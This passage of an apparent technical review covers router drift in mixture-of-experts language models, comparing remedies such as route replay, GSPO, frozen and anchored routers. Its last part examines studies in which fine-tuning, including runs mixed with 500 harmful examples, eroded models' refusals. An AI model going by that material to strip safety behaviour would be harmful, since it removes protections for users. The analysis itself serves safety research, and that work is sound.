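Ma and colleagues tested replay with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on instructions, then trained it with GRPO, making one update per batch of answers. Ordinary GRPO reached an average of 62.2 on four mathematics benchmarks before training collapsed at step 60. Multiplying each token's update by its importance ratio, capped at 2, raised the best score to 66.2 and delayed the collapse to step 105. With replay, the model reached 71.8, and training had not collapsed when it ended at step 180.

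In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng and colleagues found no such benefit with one update per batch. Replay brought the two copies' probabilities closer together but did not improve benchmark scores, and training still collapsed quickly without the importance ratio. They suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short to expose the problem. Zheng and colleagues also generated answers in a lower-precision number format, which leaves larger numerical differences for replay to deal with. In *Relax*, replay likewise reduced the mismatch in token probabilities by about 38% without changing the reward curve.

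Replay was more useful when Zheng and colleagues made several updates per batch. With two or four updates, training collapsed early without either replay or clipping. The earlier version of replay worked better with two updates, and R3 worked better with four or eight.

They attribute this to a trade-off. Replay makes the ratios more reliable, but it trains the model with experts that its current router might not choose. The finished model has no recorded choices to follow, so training optimises a slightly different model from the one people will use. Jin and colleagues also object that, under replay, an expert chosen for a token only by the current router gets no gradient from that token. *PR2* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by predicting how the router's choices will change instead of replaying old ones.

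### Using one ratio for the whole answer

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) leaves routing alone and changes the ratio. It replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over an answer of *T* tokens:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/T}$$

If a switch of experts cuts the probability of one token in a 1,000-token answer to a tenth of its previous value, and the other probabilities stay the same, GRPO gives that token a ratio of 0.1. GSPO gives every token in the answer the same ratio, 0.998, so the switch cannot distort one token's update relative to the others.

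*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) claims that the sequence ratio stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. That depends on the changes in those tokens' probabilities cancelling out. If the probability doubled for half of them and halved for the rest, the ratio would be exactly 1. If it halved for all of them, the ratio would be 0.93, far outside GSPO's clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. The 0.998 in the example would also be outside them. GSPO clips whole answers, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiments it excluded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. It still learned more efficiently and trained stably without replay, which GRPO needed to converge.

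Ma and colleagues' results with eight updates per batch support the claim that GSPO reduces the need for replay:

| Method | Best average on four mathematics benchmarks | Step of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.84 | 120 |
| GSPO | 66.76 | None by step 180 |
| GRPO with replay | 68.05 | None by step 180 |
| GSPO with replay | 69.00 | None by step 180 |

GSPO prevented the collapse without replay, but adding replay still raised its best score by 2.2 points, possibly because a sequence ratio doesn't stop gradients from going to experts that weren't used in the rollout.

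### Giving less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, reduce a token's influence according to how much its routing scores have changed. They take the *k* experts selected under the old weights in each of *L* layers and compare their old and new scores, *r* and *r′*:

$$\gamma = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\ln r'_{\ell,i} - \ln r_{\ell,i}\right|\right)$$

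One method multiplies each token's importance ratio by $\gamma$, which is 1 if the router's scores for that token have not changed. A minimum value for $\gamma$ prevents any token from losing nearly all its influence.

Like KL divergence, $\gamma$ barely changes when a token switches between nearly tied experts. In a one-layer version of the running example, $\gamma$ is 0.97 when C narrowly overtakes B, so the token keeps almost all its weight although one of its two experts has changed. If A's logit rises from 2.0 to 4.0, $\gamma$ falls to 0.37 even though the selection stays the same.

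Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1 on five mathematics benchmarks with this method, compared with 76.4 for GSPO and 71.5 for GRPO. The starting model scored 74.2, so GRPO made it worse. The gain over GSPO is small, and the method also differs from GSPO in clipping individual tokens rather than whole answers. In a 385-million-parameter model, Zhang and colleagues tried freezing the router, copying its old logits and replaying its old choices, but none made training satisfactorily stable. That model selects only one expert per token, so the result may not hold for models that select eight.

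Jin and colleagues discard whole answers instead. Before each update, they compare each answer's total use of every expert in the rollout with its total use in training. Among answers of similar length, they drop the 8% with the largest difference. Training on the remaining answers uses the current router's choices. They tested the filter in asynchronous training of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Adding it to capped importance ratios raised the best score from 65.0 to 71.2 on AIME 2024 and from 54.8 to 59.6 on AIME 2025, while replay scored 68.7 and 53.1. The filter made little difference on a set of logic puzzles.

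With one update per batch, the filter lowered the AIME 2024 score by 1.5 points and raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.1. With 16 updates, it raised them by 6.4 and 4.3 points. This fits the idea that filtering matters more when the answers are older. But Jin and colleagues did not compare the filter with dropping 8% of answers at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from choosing answers by their routing.

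### The MiMo-V2.6-Pro experiment

Keeping the two copies aligned at each step does not stop the router from drifting over a whole run. *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi, 2026) reports substantial drift in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a 1.02-trillion-parameter model that selects 8 of 384 experts per token and has no shared experts. The paper compares two reinforcement learning runs that differed only in whether the router's weights could change. Each step used about 25,000 sequences, or 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so 20 steps used at least 54 billion tokens.

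Xiaomi tracked the load on each expert in decoder layer 9. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation of the load divided by its mean. Rarely used experts are those with less than a tenth of the mean load.

| Measure at layer 9 | Trainable router, start | Trainable router, after 20 steps | Frozen router, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.78 | 2.0 | About 0.7 |
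| Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean | 6 times | 16 times | About 5.5 times |
| Rarely used experts | 0.5% | 22% | About 1% |

An equal share would be about 2% of tokens per expert. With the trainable router, the busiest expert went from processing about one token in eight to one in three, while the number of rarely used experts rose from about 2 to 84. All three measures rose steadily. Xiaomi's stated training objective has no load-balancing loss, which may help explain why the trend did not reverse.

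Xiaomi's training system uses R3. Since the two runs differed only in the router, replay was presumably on in both and did not prevent the imbalance. That would make sense, because replay reuses the routing choices from the latest rollout. If the router gradually starts to choose one expert more often, the next rollout records those choices and training repeats them.

To find the cause, Xiaomi took the model from step 20 of the trainable run and restored only the router's weights to their values before reinforcement learning. The load across the experts returned almost to its initial balance. Xiaomi reports that benchmark performance did not change, but gives no scores for the restored model.

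This is strong evidence that the changed router weights caused the imbalance in that layer. Training had also changed the router's input hidden states, but with the old router these produced nearly the original balance. Benchmark performance did not change, which suggests that the model did not need the router's changes to keep what it had learned in those 20 steps.

The load totals don't show whether the restored router sent individual tokens to their original experts. Changed hidden states may still have sent many tokens to different experts, as in Wang and colleagues' merged models. Xiaomi also did not put the new router into the original model, so the test does not show whether the new router weights alone would have unbalanced the load.

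The published load figures cover one layer of one 70-layer model, and other layers may have behaved differently. Freezing the router did not prevent every overload. In Xiaomi's main training runs, which used frozen routers, one group of processors received more than 30 times the mean load at one layer during a small part of a batch, and ran out of memory. The load over the whole batch was fairly balanced.

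Xiaomi did not measure refusals in this experiment, and its task benchmarks could have missed a change in how the model routed harmful prompts. Restoring the old router weights and then measuring refusals would test whether the changes to the router had contributed to any loss of safety.

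## Frozen, distilled and anchored routers

Remedies for router drift differ in how much they hold fixed. The strictest use a separate, frozen router whose input doesn't depend on the model's hidden states, so each token keeps its experts even when the rest of the model changes. Freezing the model's own router is less strict, because training can still change the hidden states it receives. Soft anchoring is looser still, leaving the router trainable but adding a bias or penalty that keeps it near its starting behaviour.

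### Fixing each token's experts in advance

Dai and colleagues introduced the strictest approach in StableMoE, which they designed to stop routing fluctuation during pretraining. In BASE Layer, the model whose fluctuation they measured, 29.1% of tokens still changed experts after half of training. Their remedy relies on distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Here the small model imitates only the router, and training has two stages:

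1. For the first 6,000 of 60,000 steps, the main router learns to send each token to one expert, with a penalty for uneven loads. Meanwhile, a second router learns to predict those choices from the current word alone, which it receives as a vector of 50 numbers.
2. The second router and its word vectors are then frozen. They choose the experts for the remaining 54,000 steps and in the finished model.

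If $d(x)$ is the frozen vector for word *x*, $v_i$ the second router's row for expert *i* and $w_i$ the main router's row, the selected expert *a* and its output are

$$a = \arg\max_i\, v_i\cdot d(x), \qquad y = \sigma(w_a\cdot h)\,E_a(h)$$

The first formula stays fixed in the second stage, so each word keeps the same expert. That expert's weight can still change, because the main router computes it from the hidden state. The drawback is that the choice of expert ignores context, so the word "bank" goes to the same expert whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution.

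In a model with one MoE layer of 32 experts, validation perplexity was 19.28 with the frozen second router and 19.48 when the first stage continued throughout. Adding the same fixed routing to BASE Layer lowered its perplexity from 20.04 to 19.41. Hash Layer, which assigns words to experts using a fixed, unlearned table, scored 19.63, better than the original BASE Layer. Stable routing therefore seems to help even when the assignments are arbitrary, though learned assignments work better. The differences are small, and Dai and colleagues do not report the spread between training runs.

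*Grouter* takes its routing from another model that is already trained. A network with 60 million parameters learns to reproduce the routing scores of the first MoE layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B, using only the text as input, over 2.6 billion tokens. The researchers then freeze this network and use it to choose experts in every MoE layer of a new model. If the new model has fewer experts than Qwen, they merge Qwen experts that are often chosen together. They also tune the network's last layer on 50 million tokens with a load-balancing loss, because the copied routing distributed the new data very unevenly across experts.

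After 50 billion training tokens, one small model reached a validation loss of 1.763 with this router and 2.740 with an ordinary trainable one. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 5.8 and 15.5, yet the average gain on six benchmarks was only 2.80 points. The router's design may explain the mismatch. It is a transformer encoder, and encoders normally let each token attend to later tokens. If this one does, a token's expert choice could carry information about the next token, which the model has to predict. The loss would then fall without the model becoming much better.

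Neither method has been tested in fine-tuning, so their value there is an inference. In StableMoE, the experts have 90% of training to adjust to the second router. A pretrained model's experts already suit the router they have, and a short fine-tuning run might not give them time to adjust to another. *Grouter* reports that random changes to routing did little harm after 1,000 training steps but made the loss spike later. In a fully trained MoE model with about 500 million active parameters, Chu and colleagues gave each token the routing of another token from the same text, which raised the loss by 4.47.

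A distilled copy would be far more accurate than random routing, but each of its errors would send a token to an expert that the original router would not have chosen, so using the copy would cause some drift from the start. A pretrained model would probably also need a separate copy for each layer, whereas *Grouter* can use one router for every layer because its new experts have no established roles.

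### Freezing the router's own weights

Freezing *W* still leaves the $W(h'-h)$ part of drift, and the developer has to freeze any selection bias separately.

Hidden states don't only change by accident. In standard training, the gradient passes through a frozen router to the layers before it. If *r* is the vector of logit gradients for a token, the router contributes

$$W^\top r$$

to the gradient for *h*. In the running example, with rescaled weights, *r* is (−0.353, 0.353, 0, 0) and this contribution is (0.353, 0, −0.706). Moving *h* against it by 0.3 times its length takes the hidden state from (1.5, 1.4, 1) to about (1.39, 1.4, 1.21). B's logit falls just below C's, and the layer switches to A and C without any change to the router. Earlier layers can therefore learn to reroute tokens through a frozen router. A developer could block this gradient at the router's input, but the hidden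 states would still change for other reasons.

Chu and colleagues measured how much routing still changes. They trained an ordinary MoE model, which selects 3 of 24 experts per layer, on about 0.5 billion tokens of books, mathematics, code or German, without replay. They also trained a nested model, in which one router sends tokens to groups of layers, called columns, and other routers choose experts. The table shows how often the selected set changed on the new kind of text, averaged over the four subjects.

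| Routing decision | Routers and biases frozen | Everything trainable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model: experts | 21.7% | 30.7% |
| Nested model: columns | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Nested model: experts available to every column | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Nested model: experts within a column | 25.8% | 32.6% |

In the ordinary model, freezing the routers prevented less than a third of the changes. The rest came from the hidden states. Both columns use the same strict measure, which counts a token's set of three experts as changed if even one is replaced. Some of the changes were unrelated to the new subjects, since further training on the original web text changed 11% of the ordinary model's selections.

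Freezing the router did not stop forgetting. The ordinary model's loss on web text rose by an average of 0.261 without replay and 0.076 when a quarter of the training tokens were replay, so replay is still worth using with a frozen router. All of these runs used frozen routers, so they don't show how much forgetting the freezing prevented. Xiaomi's frozen router kept expert loads steady in MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but Chu and colleagues' counts suggest that many individual tokens could still have changed experts.

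### What fine-tuning tools hold fixed

According to Lee and colleagues, who consulted the documentation in May 2026, the fine-tuning library Unsloth turns off router training entirely. NVIDIA's Megatron-Bridge, a library for large training runs, has one setting that turns off load balancing and another that balances the load without an added loss. Neither setting freezes the router by itself, and the second could add to drift on a narrow dataset if it balances the load by adjusting selection biases.

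LoRA also freezes the router's weights unless the developer chooses to adapt them.

Expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), as Lee and colleagues describe it, freezes experts according to their relevance. Training can't overwrite the frozen experts, but routers may still stop sending tokens to them, because the trained experts' outputs change and become part of the hidden states that routers in later layers receive.

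### Pulling a trainable router back

Lee and colleagues wanted the router to adapt without abandoning its pretrained choices. Their method, Router Prior Bias, starts by running the original model over the fine-tuning data. For each example and layer, it records the average routing probability of every expert, separately for the prompt and the answer. Call this average $\pi_i$ for expert *i* in a layer of *N* experts. The method limits $\pi_i$ to the range from 0.05/*N* to 5/*N*, which gives $c_i$, and then computes a bias that it adds to the router's logits:

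$$b_i = \ln c_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j \ln c_j, \qquad z'_i = z_i + \beta b_i$$

The layer selects its experts using $z'$. Every token in the same prompt or answer receives the same bias, and $\beta$, usually 1, sets its strength. Lee and colleagues remove the bias after training.

Suppose the original model's average probabilities for an answer are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The biases are then about (0.59, 0.30, −0.10, −0.80). If the logits for a token in that answer have drifted to (2.0, 1.44, 1.46, 0.2), C narrowly leads B. Adding the biases gives about (2.59, 1.74, 1.36, −0.60), so the layer runs A and B again. The anchoring is soft because C can still beat B if its logit before the bias is more than 0.41 higher than B's.

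The bias is nonzero even when the router hasn't moved. It favours experts that are common across the whole answer, even for a token that originally preferred others. So as well as undoing drift, Router Prior Bias steers unusual tokens towards typical experts from the first step.

Lee and colleagues compared it with three penalties that they added to the training loss instead:

- Router-L2 penalises the squared distance between the current and original router weights, averaged over layers: $\lambda\,\mathrm{mean}_\ell\,\lVert W_\ell - W_\ell^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$.
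- The KL penalty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, where *p* is the current router's probabilities for a token.
- The logit penalty is the squared distance between the current logits and $\ln\pi$, after subtracting each one's average across experts.

Of the four, only Router-L2 is sure to have no effect until the router's weights change. The KL and logit penalties, like the bias, compare each token with an average over its prompt or answer.

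### The gains on Moonlight

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B for five passes over 20,000 examples of mathematics or code. They used three training seeds for each main method and evaluated every resulting model five times. The accuracies below are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and LiveBench Math for models trained on mathematics, and over HumanEval, MBPP and LiveBench Coding for models trained on code. Overlap is top-*k* overlap with the original model, and comes from a single seed for Router-L2.

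| Training method | Mathematics accuracy | Overlap after mathematics | Code accuracy | Overlap after code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.85 | 1 | 12.21 | 1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 29.44 | 0.469 | 28.34 | 0.482 |
| With a load-balancing loss | 31.91 | 0.420 | 30.73 | 0.391 |
| Router Prior Bias | 45.77 | 0.485 | 41.37 | 0.481 |
| Router-L2 | 44.38 | 0.480 | 41.50 | 0.486 |

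Both anchoring methods beat the alternatives by more than 12 points on mathematics and more than 10 on code. After training on mathematics, Router Prior Bias also did better on six benchmarks outside that subject, averaging 19.53, compared with 15.65 for ordinary fine-tuning and 14.97 with the load-balancing loss.

The form of the anchor hardly mattered. The four methods averaged between 27.24 and 28.27 across all nine benchmarks after training on mathematics, compared with 20.25 for ordinary fine-tuning. After training on code, they averaged between 39.27 and 39.81, compared with 33.34. The logit penalty came last on mathematics and first on code. Changing the strength $\lambda$ of Router-L2 by a factor of 100 also had little effect, moving the average by 0.25 points on mathematics and 1.0 on code.

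Even with anchoring, more than half of the expert choices changed. On code, Router Prior Bias and ordinary fine-tuning had almost identical overlap with the original expert choices, yet their accuracies differed by 13 points. Keeping more tokens with their original experts therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. The bias may matter more because it affects which experts learn from which tokens during training. Lee and colleagues suggest that it shields experts from tokens outside their usual groups, but they did not measure this.

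Answer format may also inflate the gap. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing would score 25%. After training on mathematics, the model scored 13.71 with ordinary fine-tuning and 16.27 with Router Prior Bias. The scoring program probably failed to find a valid answer in many of the mathematics-trained models' replies. Lost knowledge does not fully explain the low scores, because ordinary fine-tuning on code gave 56.31. If anchoring also helped the model finish its mathematics answers in the expected form, some of the 16-point gain would reflect that rather than better reasoning. The original model's average is also an unreliable reference, because its GSM8K score varied between repeated evaluations with a standard deviation of about 20 points.

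### The advantage is not general

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, and on Moonlight with about 94,000 examples from a different mathematics dataset, OpenR1-Math-220k. The scores are averages over the same nine benchmarks and three training seeds.

| Method | Qwen3, mathematics | Qwen3, code | Moonlight, OpenR1 mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.96 | 64.10 | 40.44 |
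| With a load-balancing loss | 54.94 | 62.97 | 31.20 |
| Router Prior Bias | 57.58 | 63.13 | 41.40 |
| Router-L2 | 57.39 | 63.93 | – |

On Qwen3, anchoring gave no clear advantage over ordinary fine-tuning for mathematics and was slightly worse for code. On Moonlight, anchoring's advantage fell from 8 points with the first mathematics dataset to about 1 with the second, so the large gain depended on the data as well as the model.

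The evidence against restoring a load-balancing loss is more consistent, since that method scored lowest in all three columns. But it trailed by a wide margin only on OpenR1, and on Qwen3 with code the gap was within the variation between seeds. It had also narrowly beaten ordinary fine-tuning on Moonlight with the first mathematics dataset.

Moonlight's selection bias might explain part of its unusual result. Lee and colleagues turned off updates to this bias when they used Router Prior Bias, but they say only that ordinary fine-tuning used no loss other than the task loss. If the bias kept changing in those runs, it could have made their routing worse. The small gap on OpenR1 suggests that this would not fully explain the result.

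In a smaller test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with one training seed, Router Prior Bias gave a modest benefit. After training on mathematics, the average score over twelve benchmarks was 14.21 with ordinary fine-tuning and 16.12 with Router Prior Bias.

### What happens when the anchor is rigid

To test whether softness matters, Lee and colleagues built a hard version of their method. It takes the experts with the highest average probability for a prompt or answer and forces every token in that prompt or answer through them during training. With one seed on Moonlight, the nine-benchmark averages were:

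| Enforcement | Mathematics data | Code data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.25 | 32.68 |
| Soft ($\beta$ = 1) | 28.44 | 39.66 |
| Hard | 24.08 | 31.54 |

Hard enforcement lost about half of the soft version's gain on mathematics and all of it on code. It did more damage on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it lowered the average after mathematics training from 16.12 to 9.44.

This isn't evidence against freezing a router. A frozen router still chooses experts separately for each token, whereas the hard version gives hundreds of different tokens the same set. The hard version also stops forcing the choices after training, so the finished model runs with routing it did not train under, much like a model trained with route replay. Lee and colleagues argue that freezing limits adaptation, but their comparisons don't include a frozen router. The closest method they test is Router-L2, which would amount to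 freezing if $\lambda$ were large enough. Its strongest setting did about as well as the weaker ones.

Another control kept the enforcement soft but shuffled the experts' identities within groups that are often active together. This replaced 46% of the preferred experts on mathematics, yet the nine-benchmark average fell only from 28.27 to 27.23, so the anchor evidently doesn't need to specify the exact original experts. The fully scrambled control, which scored 3.59, used hard enforcement. There was no soft version of that test, so almost any steady bias might have produced some of the gain.

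### Distilling into a trainable router and adding experts

A router can be distilled without then being frozen. *Teacher-Guided Routing for Sparse Vision Mixture-of-Experts* (Kada, Yoshihashi and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers whose routers imitate a teacher, which is a small router attached to a frozen dense model. A KL penalty pulls the classifier's routing probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the penalty covers every expert, it also gives the router information about experts it did not select.

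They pretrained models of three sizes on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

| Guidance from the teacher | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 86.14% | 88.68% | 89.04% |
| In pretraining only | 86.15% | 89.18% | 90.05% |
| In pretraining and fine-tuning | 86.95% | 90.26% | 91.07% |

When guidance stopped before fine-tuning, the smallest model lost its entire advantage and the largest kept about half. This is some evidence that continuing the guidance during fine-tuning can be worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the teacher router also trains on the new images, so the classifier isn't following its original routing.

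As Kada and colleagues describe it, Dynamic Expert Specialization keeps a fine-tuned router near the routing distribution of the pretrained MoE model to reduce forgetting. This resembles the KL penalty that Lee and colleagues tested. Kim and colleagues also penalise changes in routing, but only on harmful prompts.

A developer can instead freeze the old experts and their router rows and add new experts for the new task. This works much better with a rule, like Zhao and colleagues', that keeps familiar tokens with the old experts.

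### Comparing the remedies

The table lists methods that fix expert choices first, then those that only influence them, and finally two that protect the experts themselves. The results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which methods are more effective.

| Remedy | What it holds fixed | Added cost | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableMoE's word-based router | The expert for each word | A small second router and an initial training stage | Slightly lower perplexity in pretraining | Ignores context, and would reroute some tokens if added to a pretrained model |
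| *Grouter*'s distilled router | The experts for each token in a given text | A 60-million-parameter router and 2.6 billion tokens to train it | Much lower loss in pretraining, with modest benchmark gains | Uneven load on new data, and a possible leak from later tokens |
| Frozen router | Router weights, plus selection biases if the developer freezes them | None | 21.7% of expert sets changed, compared with 30.7% | Hidden states still change |
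| Router-L2 | Nothing, but router weights stay near their starting values | A copy of the original router | Large gains on Moonlight, none clear on Qwen3 | Hidden states still change |
| Router Prior Bias | Nothing, but a bias favours the original model's usual experts | One pass over the data and about 67 million stored values for 20,000 examples on Moonlight | Large gains on Moonlight, none clear on Qwen3 | More than half of expert choices still changed |
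| KL penalty, similar in aim to Dynamic Expert Specialization | Nothing, but routing probabilities stay near the original ones | The original model's routing probabilities | About the same as Router Prior Bias on Moonlight | Can pull individual tokens towards an average |
| ESFT | The experts left out of training | Choosing which experts to train | Frozen experts cannot forget, by design | Tokens may stop using the frozen experts |
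| New experts for each task | Old experts and their router rows | More parameters with every task | Forgetting fell from 16.67 points to 4.67 with an added routing rule | New experts attract old tokens |

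## How drift on harmless data could weaken refusal

Whether anchoring a router could protect refusals depends on whether router drift weakens them in the first place. Kim and colleagues argue that it does, even when the new training data is harmless. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Refusal depends on particular experts.
2. Harmless fine-tuning changes how the model routes harmful prompts.
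3. This change makes the model use those experts less.
4. Using them less causes the unsafe answers.

There is reasonable evidence that some experts matter for refusal and that fine-tuning on harmless data changes how harmful prompts are routed. There is much weaker evidence that this change moves those prompts away from the experts that matter for refusal, or that it is why the model stops refusing.

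### Whether refusal depends on particular experts

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFEx* that models refuse less often when a few identified experts are disabled. Fayyaz and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* that changing which experts run can make answers more or less safe without fine-tuning. These experiments don't alter the model's weights, so the change in experts must cause the change in answers.

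But an expert can matter for refusal without specialising in it. One that helps the model understand chemistry would also help it refuse a dangerous chemistry question, because a model that misinterprets the chemistry may fail to identify the question as dangerous. Losing that expert would make refusal less frequent but would also worsen ordinary answers about chemistry.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *RASET* that routing differs far more with a prompt's topic than with whether its intent is harmful or whether the model refuses. On this rival account of refusal, harmful and harmless questions about chemistry go to mostly the same experts, and refusal comes from what those experts compute. Fine-tuning could then stop a model from refusing without changing which experts process its prompts.

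This is a serious objection to the idea that models refuse by sending harmful prompts to a separate set of experts. It is less damaging to the broader claim that drift can weaken refusal, because refusal could depend on only a few of the router's choices. OLMoE selects 8 experts in each of 16 layers, or 128 per token. If two of those selections were crucial for refusal, a harmful prompt and a harmless one could differ only in those two, and 98% of their routing would be the same.

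Drift could also weaken refusal if no expert responds specifically to harmful intent. Suppose the experts that usually process chemistry also contain what the model needs to refuse dangerous chemistry questions. Fine-tuning that routes chemistry prompts to other experts would then weaken those refusals, and should also make the model worse at ordinary chemistry. If refusal instead depends on experts that respond to harmful intent, refusals could fall while ordinary chemistry ability stays the same. Measuring refusals and ordinary ability for each topic would help tell these cases apart.

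### How much the routing of harmful prompts changed

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the chat versions of OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE, an Alibaba model that selects 4 of 60 routed experts per token. Before fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to 0–3% of harmful prompts.

Their measure, safety routing drift, is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')$ between the original model's routing probabilities *p* and the fine-tuned model's *p′*. They calculate it at the last token of each prompt in JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and privacy. This is a sensible place to measure drift because the hidden state there can draw on the whole prompt and the model is about to start its answer. The measure doesn't cover the answer, during which a model can still switch between complying and refusing.

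Kim and colleagues also calculated the harmfulness score at intervals during training. This is the percentage of the model's answers that Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifier labels unsafe. The harmless runs used 5,500 training examples from Alpaca. Drift and harmfulness both rose during training, with a correlation between 0.90 and 0.98 depending on the model. They call the rise in harmfulness nontrivial but plot it without listing the scores.

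A separate set of runs used 5,000 dialogue summaries from the SAMSum dataset, mixed with 500 harmful examples. Drift and harmfulness were again closely correlated, and unsafe answers increased much more. After training, the harmfulness score was 62% for OLMoE, 49% for Qwen1.5-MoE and 70% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. These figures don't show how harmless fine-tuning affects refusal, because the 500 harmful examples may be enough to teach a model to comply.

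| Model | Correlation, harmless data | Correlation, data with harmful examples | Top of the drift axis, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.0028 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.0024 |

Kim and colleagues report that the harmful examples amplified the drift. But the two sets of runs also used different ordinary data, so some of the difference could come from replacing general instructions with dialogue summaries from SAMSum. A run on SAMSum without the harmful examples would separate the two effects.

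### Whether such small drift changes any experts

Kim and colleagues describe the drift as substantial, but the values in their charts are small. When logits change only a little, the KL divergence is roughly half the variance of those changes, weighted by the original probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(z' - z)$$

A divergence of 0.0012 therefore corresponds to a typical logit change of about 0.05, and 0.0028 to about 0.075. In the running example, a divergence of 0.0009 was enough for C to replace B, but drift of this size can also leave the selected experts unchanged if the margins are wide.

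An average across layers can hide larger changes in a few of them. Even if all of OLMoE's drift were in one of its 16 layers, however, that layer's average would be at most about 0.019, or a typical logit change of 0.2. The top-*k* overlap would directly measure how many of the selected experts changed, but Kim and colleagues do not report it. Their results are good evidence that harmless fine-tuning changes the routing scores for harmful prompts, but they do not show how often it changes which experts are selected.

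They also measured drift only on harmful prompts, so routing for prompts about cooking or travel may have drifted just as much. That would show that fine-tuning had not affected harmful prompts in particular. The argument could still hold, because a general shift could also route harmful prompts away from important experts.

### Why later layers drifted more

Kim and colleagues found substantially more drift in OLMoE's upper layers, the ones closest to the output. This comparison used the SAMSum data with harmful examples, so the pattern may differ after harmless fine-tuning. They suggest that models begin to distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones around the middle layers, so the later routers would be the ones that matter for safety.

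A simpler explanation is that changes in the hidden states build up from layer to layer, which would make drift increase with depth for any prompt. Repeating the measurement on harmless prompts would test this. If drift rose in the same way on those prompts, the pattern would be weak evidence of where the model recognises harm.

Thérien and colleagues found that routing changed most in the first layers after continued pretraining, rather than the later ones, but they trained every weight on far more data and measured routing on ordinary text.

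### What the correlation can show

Almost any two quantities that rise steadily during training will have a correlation above 0.9, so a correlation that high is weak evidence that one causes the other. For example, the numbers from 0 to 10 and their square roots have a correlation of 0.96. Training loss on the new task would probably also have a strong, negative correlation with harmfulness, but that wouldn't show that a lower loss on Alpaca directly causes unsafe answers.

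The significance tests do not solve this problem. For the harmless runs, Kim and colleagues report *p*-values between 0.0001 and 0.00000007, which are consistent with a test on 11 checkpoints per run. The test assumes the checkpoints are independent, but each one is a slightly more trained version of the last. If drift and harmfulness are both high at step 400, they will probably both be high at step 450, so the later checkpoint adds little new evidence.

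Comparing prompts within a single checkpoint would be more informative, because the amount of training would be the same for every prompt. If drift weakens refusal, the prompts whose routing moved most should be the ones the model has started to answer. Kim and colleagues could check this with the data they already have. The comparison would remove the shared upward trend, but it would not prove causation, because some prompts may be more sensitive to every effect of fine-tuning.

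Comparing several fine-tuning runs at the same step would also help. Runs with different seeds, learning rates or harmless datasets would end with different amounts of drift, and if the argument is right, those with more drift should refuse less. The original harmfulness score should be similar in each run, so the comparison would not depend on how both quantities grow over time.

### The changes came through attention

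Kim and colleagues applied LoRA only to the attention matrices in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, as they did in OLMoE. Their settings were three passes over the data in batches of 32. For 5,500 examples, that is about 516 steps, which matches the length of the runs in their charts.

All the drift therefore came from changed hidden states, and freezing the routers would have made no difference. Training also left the experts unchanged, so the loss of what the safety-critical experts had learned cannot explain why the models stopped refusing.

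This rules out one alternative to Kim and colleagues' account but makes another more plausible. Hidden states determine both the routing and each expert's input. If fine-tuning weakened the part of the hidden state that marks a request as harmful, that change could have caused the drift and the unsafe answers separately.

In the four-expert layer, for example, the hidden state is initially (1.5, 1.4, 1), and the router gives A a logit of twice the third number. Suppose that the third number measures how harmful the request appears, and that A's output makes refusal more likely. If fine-tuning lowers the third number to 0.6, the logits become (1.2, 1.5, 1.4, 0.12), and the layer runs B and C instead of A and B. The example uses a much larger shift than any that Kim and colleagues plotted, to make the effect easy to see.

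The model has now lost A's contribution, as they predict. But every later layer also receives a weaker signal that the request is harmful, regardless of which experts run. Drift and refusal would still be closely correlated even if the weaker signal alone caused the damage.

The model could also keep recognising harmful requests but become more likely to answer them. Alpaca consists of instructions followed by helpful answers, so training on it rewards compliance from the first word. Qi and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for their dense model. An MoE model could learn the same tendency through its attention layers, with some router drift as a side effect.

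### Whether the important experts run less often

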